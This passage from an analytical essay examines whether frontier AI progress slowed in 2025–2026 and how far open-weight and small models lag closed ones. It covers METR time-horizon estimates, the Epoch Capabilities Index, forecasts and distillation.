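Up to 100 agents, the curves never differ by more than about 5%, which a small experiment could easily fail to detect. At a billion agents, the highest curve is more than three times the lowest, so we can't predict from the experiments what a billion agents would achieve. Even so, the highest curve gives only an eightfold gain, and people who expect a billion agents to do the work of a billion researchers are extrapolating just as far with less evidence.

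The curves could also change, because better models may divide work and use each other's results more effectively. The type of work also matters, because agents can build the parts of a large inventory system at the same time, as in Cotra's account of long software projects, while a research problem may depend on one idea that none of them has. The first kind of work is enough to matter for the plateau dispute, since agents could take over year-long projects without ever causing runaway progress in AI research. Naam himself expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology.

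### Forecasts since November

METR's study led several forecasters to shorten their timelines considerably. The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when companies would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human ones without AI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), reported that the group's members had changed their timelines only slightly in August. Three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), forecast the milestone for 2027. Eli Lifland's median forecast had previously been about 2030.

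Even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of AI speeding up progress as much as METR's figures imply. They redid the forecast using several methods, with results ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. This agreement would be more reassuring if most of the methods didn't rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own data. If Anthropic was catching up, or METR overestimated AI's contribution, several of the forecasts would be too early for the same reason.

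In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of reaching the milestone in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He and the AI Futures Project both assume that companies won't deliberately slow down, though both would like them to.

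## Has progress at the frontier slowed?

No series of capability measurements shows the best models levelling off in 2025 or 2026, and several show them improving faster than before. Most of this evidence comes from programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. There is much less evidence about work that needs judgement.

METR's time horizons are the most closely watched of these measurements. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, investors and researchers study METR's chart for signs that the boom is tapering off, and companies like OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the highest score. This gives the companies a reason to train their models on tasks like METR's, so the measured time horizons could grow somewhat faster than AI improves in general.

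### Time horizons up to spring 2026

METR first estimated in March 2025 that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, had a 50% horizon of about an hour. METR wrote in its summary, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), that models still couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work, such as a remote assistant's.

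In January 2026, METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1. The set grew from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that would take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2023 was about a fifth shorter on the larger set than on the old one.

| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
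|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The brackets give METR's confidence intervals. The two figures for the whole period agree partly because METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023.

The two trends were based on mostly the same models. The new tasks lowered the original GPT-4's measured horizon from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 and raised GPT-5's from 138 to 214, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The choice of tasks can therefore change the measured pace noticeably, but not by nearly enough to hide a plateau.

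The essay *METR Time Horizons* puts the new pace at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute. The next two results showed no sign of a slowdown.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
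| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | about 16 hours | at the limit of the test |

METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting in March 2026, but some of its pages still use older estimates, so published figures for the same model differ. The figures for GPT-5 range from 2 hours 17 minutes to the 3.6 hours in the table.

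When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes, but Opus 4.6 had already solved most of the longest tasks at least once. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

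Marcus objects that Mythos had exhausted the tasks only at a 50% success rate, and that plenty of room remains at 80%. He is right that room remains, since Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives Mythos Preview's 80% horizon as four hours. But the 80% horizon has grown at a similar rate to the 50% horizon, so using it lowers the estimate of what models can do but doesn't show that progress has slowed.

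Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI, which makes the recent growth more impressive. From GPT-4 to o1, released in December 2024, the horizon rose tenfold, from about 4 minutes to 40, mostly within that range. In the next 14 months it rose another 18-fold, to Opus 4.6's 12 hours, over a range where longer tasks are harder. Correcting for this would make progress in 2023 and 2024 look slower and the acceleration since then look larger.

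### When noise looks like acceleration

Opus 4.6 did much to persuade people that AI was accelerating. Its estimated horizon was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier. But at the low end of the interval for Opus 4.6, its horizon would have been slightly shorter than GPT-5.2's estimate of about 6 hours, and at the high end, the horizon would have doubled every two and a half weeks. In a post that Lee quotes, METR's David Rein stressed that the measurement was "extremely noisy". Lee concluded in April that nobody could yet tell whether the acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

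One such error can easily make a fitted trend appear to speed up or slow down. Suppose four models are released four months apart, with true horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, so the horizon doubles every four months. If luck with the tasks raises the last model's estimate to 16 hours, the best-fitting exponential has a doubling time of about 3.1 months, and people will report that progress has sped up. If the estimate is 4 hours instead, the doubling time is 5.7 months, and they will report a slowdown. Each of these errors is a factor of two, which is smaller than the distance from Opus 4.6's estimate to either end of its interval.

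Comparisons between models are more reliable than the intervals make them look. Much of the uncertainty comes from METR's choice of tasks, and a task that is unusually easy for AI will usually help both models. So Opus 4.6 is more likely to have beaten GPT-5.2 than the intervals alone suggest, though how much more likely is unclear.

If Opus 4.6's result had been luck, we would expect the next leading model to fall closer to the old trend. METR's estimate rose from 5.3 hours for Opus 4.5 to 16 hours for Mythos Preview, posted 140 days later. That is a doubling about every 88 days, almost exactly the pace that Time Horizon 1.1 had found for the period since 2024. This makes luck a less likely explanation, although the Mythos estimate is at the edge of what METR could measure.

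### When a finished test looks like a plateau

Saturation causes the opposite error. The two sets of mathematics problems that Epoch AI uses to illustrate the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) are a good example. The last column of the table gives the scores that the index's formula predicts for a model 20 points above GPT-5:

| Test | ECI 130 | ECI 150 | ECI 170 (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock competition | 7% | 87% | 99.8% |
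| FrontierMath | 1% | 25% | 92% |

Both steps are the same gain in capability on this scale. Scores rose by 80 points and then 13 on the competition, but by 24 and then 67 on FrontierMath. Somebody who followed only the competition might conclude that AI progress was stalling, while somebody who followed only FrontierMath might conclude that it was accelerating. Neither could tell from one test whether the pace had changed.

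METR's time horizon estimates can keep rising even after models can complete almost all the test tasks, because METR gets them from a fitted curve that can extend beyond the longest task. But the upper limit of the estimate then becomes almost meaningless, and a real slowdown could go unnoticed because too few hard tasks would be left to reveal it.

Some evidence from outside the test suggested that Opus 4.6's horizon was not simply an overestimate. Cotra pointed to agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) and ported a very large game, projects that would each take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than she would have expected from the agents' measured horizons. However, these projects have unusually precise specifications, and people hear about successes more often than failures.

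### METR's update of 20 November

In March, Cotra doubted that her colleagues could make enough hard tasks to keep up with the models until the end of the year. They published a new set on 20 November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on abilities that matter for AI research. They also describe these abilities in the full title as "getting harder to measure".

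The basic method is the same, but the new collection includes more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. The update also has an appendix of diagnostics for the time horizon. In October, Fithian had recommended reading horizons together with diagnostic plots, particularly once METR added longer tasks.

The main result is that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America, which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review. The old tasks could not have shown this, because they couldn't reliably measure time horizons beyond 16 hours. The finding is therefore the best evidence from METR's tests that time horizons did not level off after the spring. But METR tested only public models, so the update doesn't capture any progress in unreleased ones. The results also depend more on estimates of how long people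 would take as the tasks get longer, since few people will spend weeks on a timed test.

Models did worse on tasks that need judgement. In one, METR had them design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks resemble parts of AI research that a program cannot mark, such as deciding which experiment would be informative or whether an argument for a research direction is good.

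These results show how good models are now, but not how fast they are improving. If evaluations written by models went from hopeless to nearly useful over the past year, the number of useful ones would still be zero. A test that is too hard can miss progress, just as a saturated one can. METR would have to run the same tasks on older models, or on next year's, to find out how fast judgement is improving, if at all.

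Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is about to join UC Berkeley, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. He thinks a fuller understanding will take much more work. The central uncertainty is how far progress on tasks with checkable answers carries over to tasks without them. A model might learn planning and self-correction from programming and apply them to designing evaluations, or it might learn to satisfy tests, which helps little when no test exists.

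### Witkin's objections

In *Against the METR graph*, the writer Nathan Witkin argues that METR's original benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. His main objections are to the benchmark's tasks and to the people METR timed.

He argues that the tasks are too unlike real work. He takes much of his case from METR's own paper, where METR acknowledges that a program scores every task, no task involves dealing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few punish a single mistake. An agent that writes faulty code in the test can usually try again, but it may not get another chance after sending a customer the wrong contract.

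METR largely agrees. It says its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work and reports that agents did worse on the messier ones in its original study. In later work, their performance fell substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic scores. METR also says an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do eight hours of an experienced employee's work. Its best defence is that it found similar exponential growth in other fields, though the horizons were very different.

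That defence works for the pace of progress but not for its level. If agents' time horizon on messy work were always a tenth of their horizon on clean work, both would double at the same rate. Witkin's objection would apply to the pace only if that fraction were shrinking. It may be shrinking, because developers can train models far more easily on clean tasks.

Witkin also objects that METR timed an extremely small and biased sample of its own peers. METR says it hired skilled professionals, most of whom had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. This is some assurance that they were competent, but it doesn't address the sample's size and, if anything, it supports the complaint that they were unrepresentative.

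ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found that the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were wrong by as much as individual people's times differ. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation he tried. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon also doubles, so the growth from one model to the next stays the same.

An error that grows with the length of the task would be more serious. Suppose METR's times are right for one-hour tasks but double the true time for tasks it lists at 16 hours. Measured growth from 1 hour to 16, or four doublings, would then really be growth from 1 hour to 8, or three doublings. The true doubling time would be a third longer than measured, about 175 days instead of 131. If METR instead gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, its times for those tasks would be too short, and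 progress would be faster than measured. ErnestScribbler could not test for this kind of error without more data and has asked METR for it.

Witkin is right that people read too much into the chart, and a horizon of 16 hours is poor evidence that AI can do two days of a person's job. But his criticisms don't explain why each new model does better than the last on the same tasks. Even with the error in the example, the horizon would still be growing more than fourfold a year.

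### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI is a useful check on METR's trend because it combines many benchmarks and doesn't depend on how long people take to do tasks. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since late 2024. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index. Neither estimate suggests that progress has slowed, but the difference between them is only weak evidence of acceleration because they cover different periods and use different versions of the index.

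Naam cites a rule of thumb that the 80% time horizon doubles with every five-point rise in ECI. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 130 days, which is nearly the same as METR's estimate for the period since 2023. At 16.4 points a year, it would double about every 111 days. The match with METR's estimate is reassuring, but the rule comes from models that METR had tested, so some agreement was inevitable.

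The ECI and time horizons can still give different results for particular models. Marcus notes that Mythos was close to the existing trend on the ECI, even though its time horizon caused a panic. If so, Mythos advanced more on long software tasks than on the wider range of abilities that the ECI covers.

Growth is fastest on Anthropic's own version of the index, which underlies METR's estimate that the company's pace has nearly doubled. The forum post *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) puts the slope since October 2025 at 29 points a year, but it also shows that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier pace fits the data quite well. Both fits show Anthropic's models improving faster than before, but they differ on how much faster. Two of the unreleased models may also be versions of models already on the chart, in which case they add less independent evidence than two new models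 would.

Anthropic's redactions make it harder to choose between the two. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks METR's report on Anthropic "is missing too much". Cotra, who finds the report alarming, agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

Epoch AI has also examined whether the acceleration extends beyond a few favoured subjects. The three measures on which it found faster progress were concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark on which models work without external tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of work. But it had only about a year of earlier results, so it could easily have missed a change of pace. A lack of acceleration also does not mean that progress slowed,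 since scores can keep rising at the old rate.

Stanford's 2026 AI Index also found that capability was not plateauing. It surveys far more of the field than METR does, but an annual survey gives only a rough idea of the pace and doesn't cover the months since it came out. A high score on the ECI doesn't guarantee good work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither of the two models that lead the ECI met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

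### Mathematics beyond the benchmarks

Mathematics still has problems hard enough to test AI models when benchmarks are too easy. In October 2025, the best models solved about a quarter of FrontierMath. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, as Zvi reports in *AI #196*.

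This is very hard to reconcile with a plateau in mathematics that began in 2025. A model that had stopped improving after solving a quarter of a set of exam-style problems would be unlikely to contribute to a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for more than 160 years. Saturation isn't a concern either, because unsolved problems have no maximum score.

A rate of progress is much harder to get from such results. Nobody knows how many hours the proof would have taken people, so we can't place it on METR's scale. Open problems also differ enormously in difficulty, and a method that solves one may be no use for the next. Part of the success may come from larger budgets. OpenAI, for example, used 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem. To separate the model's contribution from the budget's, someone would have to give an older model the same problem and the same amount of compute.

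Like programming, mathematics suits reinforcement learning because a computer can check the finished work. A run of proofs of famous theorems therefore adds a lot of evidence about verifiable tasks, but little about tasks like designing a useful evaluation.

### What a plateau would look like

Claims that progress has slowed depend on the scale used to measure it. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no scale of capability has equal units, so a gain of 14 ECI points next year might be a smaller real improvement than a gain of 14 points this year.

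A plateau in the strict sense is easier to recognise, because new models that are no better than old ones will not improve on any sensible scale. Over perhaps a year, several leading companies would release models that did no better than their predecessors on tests with plenty of room left for improvement. The yearly gain on the ECI would fall from 14 points to nearly zero, and the time horizon would stay flat instead of growing about sevenfold a year. One disappointing model or flat scores on a saturated benchmark would not be enough to show a plateau.

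A halt in progress would take months to show up in METR's data. The top of the interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon is 2.3 times the estimate. At a doubling time of 131 days, the horizon takes about five months to grow by that factor, so for roughly that long a complete halt could be mistaken for chance variation in the estimates. If progress had stopped in September 2026, time horizons alone would probably not show it yet.

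An approaching ceiling would be harder still to spot. METR found that an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity. METR does not fit an S-shaped curve, because the early part of one looks just like an exponential, and tiny differences in the data lead to very different ceilings. If the horizon were following an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 160 hours, then at 16 hours it would still be growing at 90% of its original rate. The doubling time would have lengthened only from 131 days to 146, which is well within METR's interval. With a ceiling of 32 hours, the growth rate would already have halved, and there is no sign of that.

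OpenAI's pre-training loss did stay flat for a long stretch, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. But over the same period, the time horizon of the company's best models rose from about 4 minutes to about 6 hours, so the models became more capable even while one stage of training had plateaued.

None of the capability series shows a plateau, but they all over-represent work that a program can grade. Nobody has measured judgement for long enough to know whether it is improving at the same pace. If judgement had stopped improving a year ago, the time horizon and the list of solved theorems could still look the same as they do now.

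## How far behind are small and open models?

The best open-weight models are enormous, though people often talk as if open models were small. The parameters of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. That would fill the memory of about 50 of the largest gaming graphics cards, which have 32 gigabytes each. Most businesses that want Kimi K3 will have to rent it from a company with a data centre, much as they would rent a closed model.

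The gap between open and closed models is separate from the gap between small and large ones. On public tests, the best open-weight models are about three to six months behind the best models on sale. On private tests and long tasks, they seem to be six to ten months behind. Models that run on a single gaming graphics card were six to twelve months behind in August 2025, and a year later the best one was probably close to six months behind.

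### Counting the months

The usual way to measure the gap is to find out when a closed model first reached an open model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed to compare models over time. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

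When Moonshot released the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, open models were only 64 days behind. The lag has grown by a day every day since, and will keep growing until a better open model comes out. A lag measured on release day is therefore shorter than the average lag. Raschka puts the release-day lag at 71 days for Llama-3.1-405B, 95 for Kimi K3 and 130 for DeepSeek-R1.

Epoch AI instead averages the lag over every day in a period. In October 2025, it put the average lag at three months, or 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In May 2026, it found an average lag of four months, or 8 points, since the start of the year.

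The four-month figure is based on a lenient test of whether an open model has caught up with a closed one. Because ECI scores are uncertain, Epoch AI re-estimates them many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and an open model passes if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of these estimates. If it needed the higher score, the average lag would be six months. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, above GPT-5's 150.0 but below the 153.5 that Gemini 3 Pro had scored the previous November. By those scores it was at least five months behind, but its confidence interval runs from 148 to 159, so it may have been as good as a later model.

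These methods all rely on past results, so they can't be used to predict when an open model will reach the 368 points of Claude Fable 5.2, the current leader on Raschka's chart. They also leave out models that companies have built but not released. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. Open developers also take time to release their models, but probably less, since they seem to do less safety testing.

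### Why a short lag can leave a large gap

The capability gap between a model and the best one depends on how many months behind the model is and how fast the best models improve. The table shows how much longer the best model's time horizon would be than that of a model four months behind, at the three growth rates METR has estimated.

| Time for the frontier's horizon to double | Advantage after four months | Follower's horizon when the leader's is one hour |
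|---|---|---|
| 196 days (since 2019) | 1.5 times | 39 minutes |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 1.9 times | 31 minutes |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 2.6 times | 23 minutes |

If the lag had stayed the same, the gap in what agents can do would therefore have grown. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi estimates that the model is at least four months behind and probably six. That is a shorter lag than earlier Chinese models had, but he adds that "the months are denser now".

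Raschka's figures show the same effect. Ergo is almost twice as many days behind the leader as Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it trails by 45 points compared with Kimi's 31. The frontier must have risen by less than 14 points between the release of Fable 5 in June and the end of August, or Kimi's lag would be longer. Since then it has risen by more than 31 points, so a model three months behind has missed most of the progress of the past six months.

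Epoch AI's two figures for May are also more consistent with each other on the stricter count. If the frontier gains about 14 ECI points a year, it takes nearly seven months to gain 8 points, which is close to the six-month lag and well above the four-month one.

### Models that fit on one gaming card

In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best closed models with the best open ones that fit in the memory of a single gaming card costing less than $2,500. The average lag depended on the test:

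| Test | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a mix of benchmarks) | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (people vote for the better of two answers) | 12.4 months |

The lag was longest, at about a year, on LM Arena, where people judge the answers. This may be because developers can tune a small model to a benchmark more easily than to the tastes of thousands of people. The best closed models gained about 80 points a year there, so the small ones were about 83 points behind. That gap is modest, since a model that far behind still wins about 38% of the votes. The small models were also improving faster, at about 125 points a year.

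A graphics card's memory limits the size of the model it can run. Epoch AI assumes the user compresses each parameter to about half a byte, so a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 14.6 gigabytes. The model needs another 7.1 gigabytes for a working record of about 8,000 tokens of text, and other software needs 2.1 gigabytes, so it just fits on a 24-gigabyte card. A 32-gigabyte card can hold a model with about 40 billion parameters.

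A reasoning model can easily write 20,000 tokens before it answers, and an agent may have to keep track of far more. Qwen3.8 27B, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in August 2026, uses much less memory for this. Only 16 of its 64 layers keep a record that grows with the text. By my arithmetic

, its full 262,000 tokens would need only about 8.6 gigabytes, so the whole model would still fit on a 32-gigabyte card.

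Qwen published a detailed comparison with Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model from six months earlier. All scores are percentages or points out of 100.

| Test | What the model has to do | Qwen3.8 27B | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Work as an agent at a command line | 73.0 | 78.2 |
| NL2Repo-Bench | Write a whole software project | 42.3 | 47.6 |
| OSWorld-Verified | Operate a desktop computer | 84.3 | 72.7 |
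| AndroidWorld | Operate a phone | 81.9 | 62.0 |
| CoWorkBench (Qwen's own) | Complete long office tasks | 70.7 | 68.2 |
| IFBench | Follow precise instructions | 79.5 | 62.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 89.2 | 91.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer very hard questions from many fields | 30.8 | 40.0 |

Taken at face value, these figures show that a model that fits on a gaming graphics card has roughly matched the frontier of six months earlier, including on agent tasks. Opus 4.6 has its clearest lead on Humanity's Last Exam, which requires broad knowledge, and a small model can store fewer facts. But Qwen chose the tests and built some of them. On SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, Qwen reports 61.7 for its own model and 53.4 for Opus, but it corrected faulty tasks before testing its own model and used Anthropic's published score for Opus.

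Independent results are good but less flattering. In August, Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, one point behind two open models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). Artificial Analysis has since switched to a different set of tests with more agent work, and the model scores 20 on the new version (Artificial Analysis, *Qwen3.8 27B*). The two scores are not comparable, but the median on the new version for similar models is 11, so the model is still strong for its size.

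Half of that score comes from long reasoning, since the model scores 10 with reasoning switched off. At the highest setting, it takes almost 29 minutes and costs $3.53 per task, which Artificial Analysis considers slow and expensive for an open model of this size. A small model may therefore need less memory but not save much time or money.

### How small models get good

Hooker gives Meta's Llama 3 8B, released in April 2024, as one example of a small model beating a large one. It outperformed Falcon 180B, which a research institute in Abu Dhabi had released seven months earlier and which has more than 20 times as many parameters. The Epoch Capabilities Index shows a similar result among Meta's own models. Llama 3.1-8B scores about 118 points, while Llama 2-70B, which is a year older and almost nine times larger, scores about 113.

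Training data explains much of this. The Chinchilla study found that about 20 tokens of text per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. Falcon 180B was trained on about 19 tokens per parameter, and Llama 3 8B on almost 1,900. Training a small model for that long is an inefficient use of training compute, but it produces a good model that is cheap to run. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the amount of data per parameter in open-weight models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022.

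Distillation also helps. DeepSeek had its R1 model write out solutions, then trained smaller models from the Qwen family on them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the results:

| Model | Parameters in use | AIME (competition maths) | MATH (easier maths) | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
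| Distilled | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest distilled model kept most of R1's ability on MATH, the easier mathematics benchmark, but very little on GPQA Diamond, where guessing scores 25%. A company that tested only on MATH would badly overestimate how much of R1's ability distillation had preserved.

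Reinforcement learning can improve a small model without adding parameters. In Epoch AI's data, Qwen2.5 32B scored 47% on GPQA Diamond in September 2024. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model of the same size that the Qwen team trained with reinforcement learning, scored 59% six months later.

Sparse architectures make models cheaper to run but don't reduce the memory they need. Kimi K3 has 896 sub-networks, called experts, but uses only 16 of them for each request, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*. This saves a lot of arithmetic, but the other 880 must stay in memory because the next request may need them.

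### What the followers owe to the leaders

In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI considers three ways companies with so little compute could keep up. They could invent better methods, but richer companies can afford more experiments and higher salaries. They could copy other companies' methods, as several did within months of OpenAI's first reasoning model, but the leaders can copy methods too. The most promising way is to train on the outputs of frontier models, which Epoch AI guesses could reduce the compute needed several-fold.

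Suppose the leaders' training compute grows fourfold a year and better algorithms make it 2.8 times as effective each year, so their effective compute grows about 11-fold annually. A company with a tenth of the compute should then be roughly 11 months behind. If distillation cuts the compute the company needs to a third, the lag shrinks to about six months. This is close to Epoch AI's stricter estimate, but the inputs are so uncertain that the match could be a coincidence.

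Distillation doesn't require much data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But distillation can't replace a developer's own reinforcement learning. It also can't begin until the stronger model is available, and a new training run might then take three months, so a company that relies on distillation will always be some months behind.

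Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. The Next Web reported that in September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models to build competing ones. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that the US government sees distillation as the main reason for China's progress, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

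Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's performance to its design, which it says turns compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2's did. Zvi thinks distillation from Claude clearly contributed but falls far short of a full explanation, because Kimi K3 is also the largest open model so far. To measure how much distillation contributed, a developer would have to train the same model with and without the outputs of closed models and compare the results. None of the companies involved has much reason to publish such a test.

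If the leading developers sell their best models only to selected customers, or keep them for their own research, followers that depend on distillation will fall further behind.

### Public and private tests

Developers can see the questions in a public benchmark and train a model on thousands of similar ones. The model's score then rises more than its general ability does. Private tests make this kind of training harder.

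*How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 forum study, compares open and closed models on nine public and eight private benchmarks. It sets a series of thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measures how long after the first closed model the first open model crossed each one. Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

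The forum study's estimate is longer than some others partly because of its method. Suppose a new open model crosses four thresholds at once, and different closed models had crossed them 10, 8, 6 and 4 months earlier. Raschka's method would use only the highest threshold and give a lag of four months, while the forum study would average all four lags and give seven. The forum study uses the same method for public and private tests, so the method can't explain why the lag is longer on private ones.

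The true lag on private tests may be somewhat shorter than the measured eight to ten months. To keep private questions secret, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes work slightly worse. OpenAI also has access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, which the study counts as private, and this could raise its models' scores. But according to the study, the lag in real work is probably longer than eight to ten months, because closed developers have more business customers to learn from and care less about benchmarks.

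How close Kimi K3 comes to the frontier can depend heavily on the test. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts 19 of Moonshot's 35 published benchmarks on which K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol, and 12 on which it beat Claude Fable 5. But K3 was far behind the frontier in cyber and mathematical abilities, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, which cites an independent British test for the cyber result. Cloutier and colleagues found that K3 may outscore Fable 5 on benchmarks they selected, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work.

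### Longer tasks

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported how GLM-5.2, an open model from Zhipu AI, did on short and long cybersecurity tasks. On 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, it did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier.

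DeepSeek V4-Pro showed a larger difference. It matched a five-month-old frontier model on the narrow tasks, but in the network attack it did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not been at the frontier even when it was new. We would expect this if small differences in reliability add up over many steps. But AISI has few such networks, and it can't tell whether the models stalled because they planned badly or because they couldn't get past one obstacle.

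METR's time horizons offer mixed evidence. A reader of the forum study noted that a Kimi K2 model from November 2025 had a 50% horizon of 58 minutes, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was almost nine months older. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, fitted trends to METR's data in September 2026 and found a lag of only 4.4 months. Mozilla estimates that the horizon doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones.

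If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. That seems unlikely, because open-model developers learn so much from the closed models they follow. Mozilla's doubling time for closed models is also longer than METR's estimate of 131 days for the frontier since 2023, so Mozilla's result may depend heavily on which models it included. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

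### Is the lag getting shorter?

Cloutier and colleagues of the research firm SemiAnalysis argued in August 2026 that open models are catching up at an increasing pace. They divide the history of language models into three eras and choose suitable benchmarks for each, because older tests can't distinguish today's models. In each era, they measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model. In the reasoning era, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview, it took 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 matched Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 in six months. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

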